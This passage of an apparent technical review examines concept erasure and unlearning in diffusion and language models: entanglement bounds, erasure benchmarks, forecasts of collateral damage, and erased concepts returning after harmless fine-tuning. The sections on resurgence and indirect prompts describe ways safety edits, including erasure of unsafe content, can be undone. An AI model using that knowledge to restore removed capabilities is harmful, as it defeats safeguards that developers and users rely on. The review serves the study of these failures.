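Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, turn overlap into a number that a developer can estimate from the original model. For each prompt $p$ they record an activation vector $\Phi(p)$ from a cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net, halfway through denoising. The vectors of all the prompts that produce a horse make up the horse region, written $R_{\text{horse}}$. They widen each region by a radius $\rho$ and define the entanglement coefficient as

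$$\kappa=\frac{\text{volume of } R_{\text{horse}} \text{ shared with any other concept's region}}{\text{volume of } R_{\text{horse}}}.$$

The value of $\kappa$ ranges from 0, when no other concept shares the region, to 1, when other concepts cover all of it.

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly, so the researchers estimate $\kappa$ from samples. They run the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept word. For each target they consider ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated controls, such as a cactus, and keep the neighbours whose average activation is close to the target's. The radius is the median distance between two samples of the target. The estimate of $\kappa$ is the share of the target's samples that lie within this radius of at least one sample from a neighbour.

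The estimates for Stable Diffusion 1.4 were 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. Mares alone covered 78% of the horse samples, donkeys 41% and mules 22%. With 50 independent samples, an estimate of 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.055, so the method cannot reliably rank cat, horse and bear.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The values 0.81 and 0.27 cannot be shares of 50 samples, which would be multiples of 0.02, so they must come from another sample size or from an average. Wang and colleagues also report that castle's estimate stays at 0.27 when a stricter threshold leaves it with only one neighbour, which contradicts their statement that none of its neighbours covers more than 12% of the castle samples.

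### The bound and its proof

Wang and colleagues use $\kappa$ to derive a minimum side effect for any erasure:

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target, and $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the average distance the erasure moves the activations for prompts about other concepts. $L$ describes how sensitive the pictures are to such movements. If an activation moves a distance $d$, the probability of drawing any given concept changes by at most $L\times d$.

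The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse before the erasure. Afterward, it produces one with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the probability has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$. By the definition of $L$, the activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. The researchers estimate $L$ at 0.174, so if horses are allowed in 5% of pictures, the activation must move by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5.

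The next step of the proof concerns prompts about other concepts whose activations fall in the horse region. It assumes that the erasure moves these activations at least as far, because they lie among the activations that had to move. If such prompts make up a share $\kappa$ of all prompts about other concepts, the average movement is at least $\kappa$ times 5.5, even if the rest do not move. With the estimates above, this minimum is 4.4 for horse and 1.5 for castle. The bound follows because $\gamma$ must be at least as large as the average movement.

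The weak point is that $\kappa$ is the fraction of the horse region that other concepts cover, whereas the proof needs the fraction of all non-horse prompts that fall in the horse region. An appendix assumes that this second fraction is at least $\kappa$, a condition it calls mass-volume regularity. According to the paper, the condition holds when each concept's prompts are spread roughly evenly over its region.

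Spreading the prompts evenly across concepts does not make the assumption true. The researchers' classifier uses 65 labels. If the model knew only those 65 concepts, the average would give each of the 64 non-horse concepts equal weight. Horse has seven neighbours, and the researchers say its overlap with other concepts is negligible, so at most 7/64, or 11%, of the prompts could fall in the horse region. The assumption requires 81%. With thousands of concepts, the share would be far smaller.

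If $q$ is the true share, the bound $\gamma\ge q(1-\varepsilon)/L$ holds without this assumption. The bound still rules out a perfect erasure with no effect on other activations whenever $q$ is above zero, but the minimum for horse falls from 4.4 to at most 0.6. To forecast damage to donkeys in particular, a developer could measure the reverse share, which is the proportion of donkey samples that fall in the horse region.

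The estimate of $L$ is also a problem, because the researchers measured it by changing the prompt in the original model, while the proof compares the original model with the edited one. An edit to later layers might remove the horse while barely changing the activation at the measured layer. $L$ would then have to be very large, and the minimum would be close to zero.

The theorem also concerns activations rather than pictures. $L$ limits how much a picture can change when its activation moves, but the picture need not change at all. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect more damage where concepts overlap, but it takes an experiment to find out whether pictures of donkeys get worse.

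### Thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues compared thirteen erasure methods on the five targets. For the erasure score, they generated pictures from prompts that name the target and measured the percentage in which a classifier did not detect it. The neighbour score is the classifier's success rate on neighbours after erasure, as a percentage of its rate for the original model.

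| Method | How it intervenes | Erasure score | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | Formula | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | While the model runs | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | Fine-tuning | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| EraseDiff | Fine-tuning | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | While the model runs | 91.4 | 64.7 |
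| SAeUron (four animals only) | While the model runs | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | While the model runs | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| RECE | Formula | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | Fine-tuning | 99.8 | 18.0 |

No method averaged above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbours, although TRUST came within four points. Methods with the same level of erasure still differed greatly in how much they damaged neighbours, and most of STEREO's damage was avoidable. CPE erased almost as much as STEREO and kept four times as much of the neighbours. SLD left fewer targets reachable through indirect prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack" (0.5% compared with STEREO's 3.5%), and its neighbour score was 41 points higher.

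The neighbour scores for individual targets show how well $\kappa$ forecasts the damage:

| Target | Estimated κ | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | Erased Stable Diffusion | SAeUron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 | 83.1 | 83.0 | – |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 87.4 | 85.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 | 71.4 | 81.1 | 82.5 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 | 67.4 | 58.0 | 63.5 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 | 4.3 |

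STEREO and AdvUnlearn erased at least 93% of every target, and their neighbour scores fall consistently as $\kappa$ rises, but the size of the fall does not closely match the rise in $\kappa$. STEREO's score fell by only 4 points from castle to cat, where $\kappa$ rises by 0.50, but by 26 points from cat to dog, where $\kappa$ rises by 0.12. Erased Stable Diffusion did best on the neighbours of dog, the target with the highest $\kappa$, but it also erased only 75% of dogs. $\kappa$ is therefore of little use unless the developer also knows how strongly the method will erase.

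The choice of neighbours also makes these results harder to interpret. Dog's five neighbours (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are all dogs. A developer who erases "dog" would presumably want labradors to disappear too, so STEREO's score of 1.8 may reflect thorough erasure rather than damage. Four of horse's seven neighbours (pony, mare, stallion and foal) are horses. Only one of cat's neighbours, kitten, is a cat in the everyday sense, and castle's are mostly other kinds of large building. Ranking the five targets by the share of their neighbours that are kinds of the target gives the same order as ranking them by $\kappa$.

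To fill the gap between castle and the animals, the researchers added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, and tested four methods on them. The average neighbour score fell only from 65.0 for snake ($\kappa=0.37$) to 58.8 for car ($\kappa=0.83$), despite the wide range of $\kappa$. Within individual methods, the rank correlations ranged from −0.2 to −0.7. The added targets still strengthen the case for $\kappa$, because STEREO's neighbour scores over all ten targets have a rank correlation of −0.81 with it. The neighbours of snake, fish, tree and car are almost all kinds of the target, yet STEREO damaged them less than it damaged the dogs, so the choice of neighbours does not explain the whole trend.

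However, the same neighbours cast doubt on some of the apparent successes. Only three of the results reported for individual targets exceeded both 90 on erasure and 80 on neighbours. Two were for castle, and the third was for snake with Erased Stable Diffusion. Snake's neighbours include the cobra, python and rattlesnake, so a neighbour score of 81.3 means the model could still draw snakes when asked for them by species.

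### How stable the forecast is

The estimate of $\kappa$ depends on the layer and denoising step used to measure it. For castle, it is 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40, and it ranges from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers. The ranking of the targets is more stable, but castle is the only one of the original five with a low $\kappa$, so the test depends heavily on castle's estimate.

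Wang and colleagues also tested the bound by measuring how far STEREO moved the neighbours' activations. The average movement was 75.9 for castle and between 233 and 257 for the four animals. If STEREO caused only the minimum movement, dividing $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)$ by that movement should give the same $L$ for every target. The values of $L$ agreed to within 8%, which looks like strong support for the bound.

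But the theorem requires the movements and the values of $\kappa$ to come from the same layer, and these movements come from a later one. The paper also gives $\kappa$ for the later layer, including 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. With those values, $L$ ranges from 0.0015 to 0.0050, a factor of more than three, so the close agreement does not confirm the formula.

There are few results from newer models. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the researchers tested one method on three targets. Its neighbour score was 90.9 for cat, 85.0 for castle and 77.1 for dog, the order that $\kappa$ predicted. Castle's $\kappa$ was 0.72 on SDXL, so a developer would have to measure $\kappa$ again for each model.

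FLUX, an image model with a different design, has no equivalent of the layer used to measure $\kappa$. A substitute measure gave nearly complete overlap even for aeroplanes and teapots, so it could not distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones. Erasing dog, cat or castle cut the neighbour score to between 36 and 41, while unrelated controls stayed above 95. Damage near the target is therefore at least as much of a problem on FLUX, but nobody has shown that $\kappa$ can forecast it there.

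### Does entanglement cause the damage?

Dogs differ from castles in many ways besides overlap, so comparing targets cannot establish that overlap causes the damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the target and data the same and varied the model. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. To separate biology from other knowledge, they used SGTM, which steers a subject into reserved weights, for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They did not delete the reserved weights afterwards.

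Using three measures of the models' final-layer activations, the researchers confirmed that biology was more separate from other subjects when SGTM had run for longer. They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent trains the model to predict biology text less well while also training it on other text. Weight divergence regularisation trains the model on other text while pushing its weights away from their original values. RMU disrupts the model's representations of biology.

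Damage was compared at the point where each method had raised the model's loss on biology by 0.4. In the least entangled models, the rise in loss on other subjects was about four times smaller with weighted gradient ascent and with RMU, and 1.3 times smaller with weight divergence regularisation. The difference for weight divergence regularisation is uncertain because the error ranges overlap. RMU did so little damage to other subjects that its fourfold difference is small in absolute terms.

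Medicine, chemistry and the environment were the hardest test, because the unlearning methods did not train on these subjects and so did not protect them. Weighted gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage in the less entangled models as in the more entangled ones. Weight divergence regularisation also did less damage in the less entangled models, but the error ranges overlapped. The damage from RMU showed no clear order.

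This is the best evidence that entanglement is a cause of off-target damage, since the models had the same data and unlearning method. It is not quite conclusive because, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, SGTM changes more than entanglement. SGTM also concentrates biology in a few weights, which alone could make the subject easier to remove. In the original SGTM experiment, the model also learned biology less well, so a rise of 0.4 in loss may be a different amount of forgetting than in a model that knew more.

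The six models also fell into two clusters, with SGTM running for up to 40% of training in one and at least 60% in the other. The experiment therefore compares high with low entanglement and provides little evidence about the levels in between. A developer could use it to predict that a more entangled concept will be harder to erase cleanly, but not to estimate how many points of damage to expect.

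### Forecasts from the text to be forgotten

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to forecast the amount of damage. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets from each topic, with 50 passages per set. They then made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B forget each set in separate runs, using three unlearning methods. The methods were gradient ascent, which does nothing to protect other knowledge, and two gentler ones, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and a self-distillation method called UNDIAL.

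The measure of damage was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. After gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. Damage followed the same order for both models and all three methods, though with the gentler methods perplexity on the forgotten passages rose by only 5% to 65%.

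Perplexity made the difference in damage between near and distant topics look larger than it was. After gradient ascent, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3 points for the forgotten material, 3.6 for the same topic and 2.9 for other topics, so distant topics were damaged almost as much as near ones. In image models, by contrast, erasures mostly spared unrelated concepts, so how far the damage spreads depends on the model and the method.

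Su and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict the damage ratio,

$$\text{damage ratio}=\frac{\log(\text{rise in perplexity on the tested passages})}{\log(\text{rise in perplexity on the forgotten passages})},$$

where each rise is the perplexity afterwards divided by the perplexity before. A ratio of 0 means no damage and 1 means that the tested passages suffered as much as the forgotten ones. The average rises for gradient ascent on Llama correspond to about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

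The predictors used 80 features of the texts, including length, vocabulary and the distance between the two sets of passages as measured by a separate language model. They did not need gradients or any results from the unlearned model. Distance was the most useful single feature. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) and *GONE* (2026) found the same link between closeness and damage using distances inside the model to be unlearned.

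To test the forecasts, the researchers held back one topic entirely. They scored three kinds of predictor by R², the share of the variation that a forecast explains. The best result among the three is too favourable, because nobody would know in advance which kind would do best on a new topic. The fairer figure comes from the predictor that had done best in cross-validation on the other nine topics:

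| Model and method | Best predictor on the new topic | Predictor chosen by cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.89 | 0.87 |

A developer could therefore expect to explain at least half of the variation in damage on a new topic, and more with UNDIAL. This is useful, but the estimate comes from a single held-back topic, and the developer would first have to run many unlearning experiments with the same model and method.

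The order of the forecasts matters more than their size when choosing what to inspect first, but the paper appears to contradict itself on how accurate that order is. In a table for Llama, with each topic held out in turn, the rank correlation between forecast and actual damage is 0.54 for gradient ascent, 0.56 for NPO and 0.59 for UNDIAL. The text describing the same kind of test gives 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both models.

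The 0.93 for gradient ascent could in principle come from Qwen alone. The UNDIAL figures cannot both be right if they measure the same thing, because the range in the text includes Llama. The cross-validated R² values fit the higher figures better, since Llama's R² of 0.82 for gradient ascent implies an ordinary correlation of at least 0.90. But an ordinary correlation can be high because a forecast separates same-topic passages from the rest, even if it ranks the rest poorly. Perhaps the table averages correlations calculated within each topic, while the text pools all the pairs. Until someone recalculates the figures, 0.54 is the safer one for a developer who wants to rank the knowledge at risk from a single erasure.

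The table also compares the full set of features with distance alone, which gave 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. The other features added nothing for UNDIAL.

### Learning from random ablations

Forecasts of what happens when components are switched off come from a separate line of research. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, present a method called COAR, which learns from trial ablations. It sets a random 5% or 10% of a model's components to zero, records the model's score on one input, and repeats this many thousands of times with different random sets. It then fits a linear formula,

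$$\text{predicted score}=b+\sum_{\text{components kept}} w_i ,$$

in which $w_i$ estimates how much component $i$ contributes and $b$ is a constant. To forecast the effect of removing a new set, one adds up the weights of its members.

The researchers tested COAR on three image classifiers:

| Classifier | Components | Removed each time | Trial ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
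| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision Transformer | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 |

COAR's forecasts correlated better with the true scores than those of four simpler methods on random sets of components held out from training. One of the simpler methods ablated each component alone and added up the effects, and another estimated each effect from a gradient. COAR's forecasts still correlated best when the held-out sets were larger or smaller than those in training. The researchers also used COAR's weights to choose ablations that made a classifier forget a class.

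A developer could use the same method to forecast off-target damage. One formula would predict the score for "horse" and another the score for "donkey", and the donkey formula would estimate the harm from removing the horse components. The same trial ablations could be used for both formulas, because each damaged model can draw both animals. But this would be slow for Stable Diffusion, where 50,000 trials at one second per picture would take about 14 hours for a single prompt.

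The larger problem is that an erasure removes a deliberately chosen set of components, whereas COAR trains and tests on random sets. Suppose either of two heads can supply the same 10 points of the "horse" score, so the score falls only if both are removed. When COAR removes a random 10% of components, removing one of these heads matters only 10% of the time, when the other is also missing. COAR therefore gives each head a weight of about 1 and forecasts a loss of about 2 points for removing both, but the true loss is 10. Self-repair makes such pairs likely, and an erasure that targets every component for "horse" would tend to remove both heads.

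The forecast can also be too high. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied attention heads involved in sycophancy and found that removing the six main ones together had only 17% to 24% of the effect predicted from removing each one separately.

One remedy is to include interactions in the formula. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits terms for combinations of heads as well as single heads, again using trial ablations. Llama-3.1-8B answered history questions more accurately when the heads to remove were chosen with this method than when they were chosen with a purely linear formula. Another remedy is to remove more components in each trial, so that main components and their backups are more often missing together. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removed 75% of the heads at a time. Fewer heads were needed to account for the model's behaviour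 when the share removed was above 50% than when it was smaller.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) forecasts damage without trial ablations. It calculates how strongly each component influences all later attention heads or feed-forward blocks, then compares this score with the rise in perplexity when those later parts no longer receive the component's output. Among components in the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation between the score and the rise in perplexity was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for feed-forward blocks. This is good evidence that developers can identify important components in advance. But the test used general text and removed one component at a time, so the results don't show which concepts a joint removal would damage.

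### Removed components and updated weights

The forecasts that identify concepts at risk come almost entirely from methods that update weights, as in the impact charts, the graded-entanglement experiment and *PreUnlearn*. The forecasts from ablations concern removed components, but researchers have tested them on random sets or single components rather than on the neighbours of an erased concept. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) comes close to combining component removal with a forecast for neighbouring concepts. It uses gradients to score how much each component of a diffusion model contributes to a target concept, then ablates the components with the highest scores. It hypothesises that other concepts will survive and checks this after the ablation, but a developer could calculate the same scores for a neighbouring concept such as "donkey" beforehand and see which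 components score highly for both concepts.

SAeUron is the only method Wang and colleagues compared that switches something off. It uses a second network to split activations into simpler features, and sets one feature to zero for each target while the model runs. Its neighbour scores fall in the order of $\kappa$, from 85.6 for cat to 4.3 for dog. This only hints that overlap forecasts the damage from ablation, because the test covered just four animals and three of them are too close in $\kappa$ to rank reliably. SAeUron also left the target in 14% to 28% of the pictures, and the neighbours of "dog" were again all dogs.

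A developer can measure overlap and distance before either a weight update or a removal, so both measures may well carry over from updates to removals. The size of the damage will not carry over, so a developer would have to train a predictor like the one in *PreUnlearn* on data from removals instead. Collecting that data would take less compute than collecting the original data, because each unlearning run in *PreUnlearn* trained an eight-billion-parameter model for five passes over the forget set, whereas an ablation needs no training. A developer could remove the components for each of 100 concepts from a separate copy of a model, test every copy on the other 99 concepts, and check the predictor's forecasts on a group of concepts left out of its training.

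## Follow-up studies of concepts that return with further training

Forecasts and audits describe a model right after an erasure. But users later fine-tune models on their own pictures or text, and an erased concept sometimes returns even when the new material doesn't include it.

### Measuring regrowth

The recovery fraction is the share of the lost ability that later training restores:

$$R=\frac{\text{score after retraining}-\text{score after erasure}}{\text{original score}-\text{score after erasure}}.$$

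If a model draws a horse in 95 of 100 pictures before the erasure, 5 after it and 70 after fine-tuning, the recovery fraction is 65/90, or 72%. Unlike a measure of compensation such as the Portal formula, this fraction does not show how much of the recovery comes from other parts of the model taking over. It also becomes unreliable when the erasure barely worked, because it is divided by the drop that the erasure caused, which is then small.

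### Where a pruned concept goes

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) made the first close study of where a pruned concept reappears in a model. They fine-tuned three small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

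In DistilBERT, pruning cut the F1 score, which combines the accuracy of the labels with the share of names found, from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining (passes through the training data) raised it to 0.915, about 98% of its original value. The damaged model relearned quickly from thousands of labelled examples, but the experiment did not test whether place names would return without those examples. The score also covers every kind of name, so it doesn't directly measure the pruned concept.

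The last layer originally held 22% of the neurons that responded most to place names, and layer 4 held 14%. After retraining, the last layer's share fell to 9% and layer 4's rose to 20%. In GPT-2, the concept spread more evenly. Neurons that began responding to place names tended to have responded to something similar before. One DistilBERT neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well.

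Part of the shift between layers may come from the method. Pruning removed the last layer's most responsive neurons, so that layer would have ranked lower even if the concept had not moved. Lo and colleagues also warn against definitely linking what a neuron held before to what it relearned. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar content whether or not they had learned place names.

The same model provides the only comparison with random pruning:

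| Neurons removed from DistilGPT2 | Original F1 | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| Random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Lo and colleagues take the drop after concept pruning as confirmation that they had removed the neurons most important to the task. But in DistilGPT2, random pruning did more than four times as much damage, so the neurons ranked highest were not the most important ones. The likely reason is that random pruning removed far more of the lowest layer, on which all the others depend. By the paper's layer counts, it removed about half of that layer in DistilGPT2, while concept pruning removed under 4%. In DistilBERT, concept pruning removed about 43% of the lowest layer, which could account for much of the collapse to 0.034. The concept-pruned DistilGPT2 may also have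 recovered quickly just because it was only lightly damaged.

The recovery fraction after two epochs is 141%. A value above 100% means the model performed better on the task than it did before pruning, but the extra training might have produced that improvement even without pruning. An unpruned copy given the same extra training would have been a fairer reference.

### Retraining larger pruned models

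Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studied models of up to seven billion parameters that specialise in mathematics or code. Removing the 35% of feed-forward neurons least specific to mathematics from the larger maths model reduced its accuracy from 94.5% to 57.9%. Fine-tuning on maths problems raised it to 73.8%, a recovery of 44%. The other three models recovered between 43% and 59% at the same level of pruning.

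Removing the 10% of neurons most specific to the task destroyed the skill completely. This removal is closer to what concept erasure attempts, but the retraining results cover only the models that lost the least specific neurons, so they don't show whether a model can rebuild a skill after losing the main neurons for it.

Some of the performance that returns with further training may not reflect the return of the removed skill. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, found that pruned language models lose the ability to follow instructions long before they lose knowledge or reasoning. Training on instructions restored the most performance. A maths score can therefore rise because the model has started to answer properly again, and only tests of unrelated abilities would reveal this.

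How a developer removes a component also affects whether it can return. ConceptPrune sets individual weights to zero but leaves the neurons before them active. The gradient for such a weight is the neuron's activity multiplied by the error at the output. This product is usually nonzero, so ordinary fine-tuning can regrow the same weight. If all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, its activity is normally zero and no gradient reaches it. Unless later training adds new weights around it, the neuron stays inactive and other neurons would have to take over its role.

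### Concept resurgence in image models

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, gave the name concept resurgence to the return of an erased concept after harmless fine-tuning. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, all of which update weights, and then fine-tuned each model on material that excluded the target. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained for 1,000 steps on 250 pictures of ten others. The table gives the percentage of pictures that still showed the target before and after this training:

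| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Cars, ships and birds | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| Self-distillation (SDD) | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| Scissorhands (SHS) | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
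| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The original model's celebrity score was above 99%, so the recovery fraction was about 95% for Erased Stable Diffusion, 37% for MACE and 0.3% for Unified Concept Editing. Results for each of Erased Stable Diffusion and Unified Concept Editing were much the same on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

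The object test is the best evidence that the new training material need not resemble the target for the concept to return, because the researchers trained on things such as trout, roses and lobsters. The Iron Man test used only five prompts, so its figures are rough. Unified Concept Editing was stable on unsafe content, but this means little because about 65% of the pictures were still unsafe after erasure.

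A little further training was sometimes enough to bring erased concepts back. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps brought back 12% of the pictures. With Erased Stable Diffusion, concepts returned more when more of them had been erased, but the other six methods showed no such trend.

Erased objects occasionally appeared in response to unrelated prompts. This happened in under 1% of 2,000 prompts with four of the methods and never with the other three. In one case, a model that had cars erased and was then fine-tuned produced a car when prompted for an airplane. A filter that blocks the word "car" would not prevent such cases.

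### A linear model of resurgence

To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a model that estimates the noise in a picture with a single matrix, as $Wx_t$. The noisy picture is $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean picture and $\epsilon$ the noise. Erasing a concept removes everything that $W$ outputs along a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$, the erased subspace. The gradients from later training span another set of directions, $\mathcal{S}$. Their main result is a minimum for the part of the new gradient that falls in the erased subspace:

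$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla L\rVert\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}}).$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ and $P_{\mathcal{S}}$ keep only the part of a vector that lies in $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ respectively, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, and $\gamma$ is meant to measure the overlap. For instance, training on donkeys would change the weights along the directions for hooves and manes that erasing "horse" had cleared. A second bound implies that the weights change more when the new pictures vary little along the erased directions.

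The bound does not establish the paper's conclusion that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. Because $\gamma$ is a smallest eigenvalue, a single direction without overlap makes it zero, however strongly the others overlap.

One can also calculate the gradient exactly. The following calculation is an extension made here, not part of the paper. With nothing left of $W$ in the erased subspace, the gradient there is $-2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,P_{\mathcal{C}}$, whatever the new pictures show. Noise points in every direction, so any picture teaches the model to remove noise from the erased directions too. Those weights will therefore change, but the concept need not return for good. Along a single direction, training pulls the weight towards

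$$w=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{\alpha s+1-\alpha},$$

where $s$ is how much the training pictures vary along that direction. Take $\alpha=0.5$. If the original pictures had $s=1$, the original weight was 0.71, and the erasure set it to 0. New pictures with the same variation would bring it back to 0.71. New pictures with no variation in that direction would pull it to 1.41, at which point the model treats everything along that direction as noise. On the way it would pass 0.71, so the concept could return briefly and then vanish again.

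Real image models are far from linear. Still, the calculation suggests that overlap may determine whether a concept stays, and that a single measurement at the end of training could miss its return.

### Destroyed or avoided

The distinction that Lu and colleagues draw between destruction and avoidance seems to help predict how easily a concept will return with further training. If a model can still draw horses but has been steered away from them, later training would only have to repair the link between the word and the picture. If the erasure destroyed the concept, the model would have to learn it again from examples.

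One of their tests shows how much of the ability to generate a concept remains after erasure by avoidance. The original model ran the first ten of fifty denoising steps, and the edited model ran the rest. The target appeared in 62.1% of the resulting images after Unified Concept Editing and in 3.2% after gradient ascent, compared with 78.0% for the unedited model. Yet Unified Concept Editing, a clear case of avoidance, showed the least regrowth of the seven methods in the resurgence experiments.

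Results for two versions of Erased Stable Diffusion also contradict the simple forecast. ESD-X changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, and ESD-U changes the other layers. When Lu and colleagues searched for artificial inputs that would recover the target, they succeeded in 65.9% of images with ESD-X and 31.8% with ESD-U. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that further training restored erased concepts sooner in ESD-U. They fine-tuned the models in ten stages, starting with material close to the target and then moving away from it. Golf balls returned at the first stage with ESD-U and at the fourth with ESD-X. Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth stage with ESD-U and did not return with ESD-X.

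How easily users can get around an erasure therefore poorly predicts how easily further training undoes it. A plausible reason is that training on unrelated data does little to restore a broken link between a word and its concept. A gradient update to the matrices that process words is a sum of terms built from the word vectors in the new captions, so it changes how the model treats "horse" only to the extent that the vector for "horse" overlaps with those vectors. If this is right, training on captioned pictures of horses would probably undo an erasure made with Unified Concept Editing. The resurgence experiments deliberately excluded such pictures.

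Knowledge erased by gradient ascent, the clearest case of destruction in image models, may still return with further training. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks small enough that one can read their knowledge from the weights. Each network learned to recognise several logical clauses, and the researchers erased one without harming the rest. Gradient ascent left the weights pointing in almost exactly their original direction. Training on the other clauses alone then restored the erased one within 60 epochs in 46% of runs. After erasure with a task vector, which subtracts the weight changes that strengthen the target, the clause returned in 83% of runs.

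In the task-vector networks, the researchers also found that over 90% of the weights' movement during this training was along the line of the original erasure. The weights for clauses that had not been erased moved along it too, so training was undoing the edit as a whole. Image models are vastly larger, but the result explains how unrelated training could bring back a concept without teaching it.

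### Why unrelated text can revive an answer

The effect also occurs in language models. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning left the internal representations in the first two-thirds of the layers almost unchanged and mainly altered those in the later layers. This is more consistent with the model avoiding the unlearned knowledge than with that knowledge being destroyed.

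Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested which kind of harmless text restores forgotten answers when a model is fine-tuned on it. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten invented authors and then checked whether it would still give their full names. Fine-tuning on questions about these authors that didn't ask for their names restored few of the names, even though the text contained them. Many more of the forgotten names returned after fine-tuning on questions that asked for the names of different authors. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the stock phrase "the full name of the author is", and training on sentences of the same form restored the phrase, followed by the forgotten name.

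Shared wording between the training captions and test prompts might also explain part of the resurgence in image models. Both used forms such as "A portrait of" followed by a name for celebrities, and "a photo of the" for objects.

Yoon and colleagues also show that the timing of a measurement can mislead. In an earlier benchmark, closely related text revived the most knowledge, but the benchmark measured each model after one epoch, so models trained on larger datasets had taken more training steps. When the researchers gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest score during training, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. Meaningless filler text restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text on the subject. However, taking the highest of many noisy scores makes recovery look somewhat larger than it is.

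### Attempts to prevent regrowth

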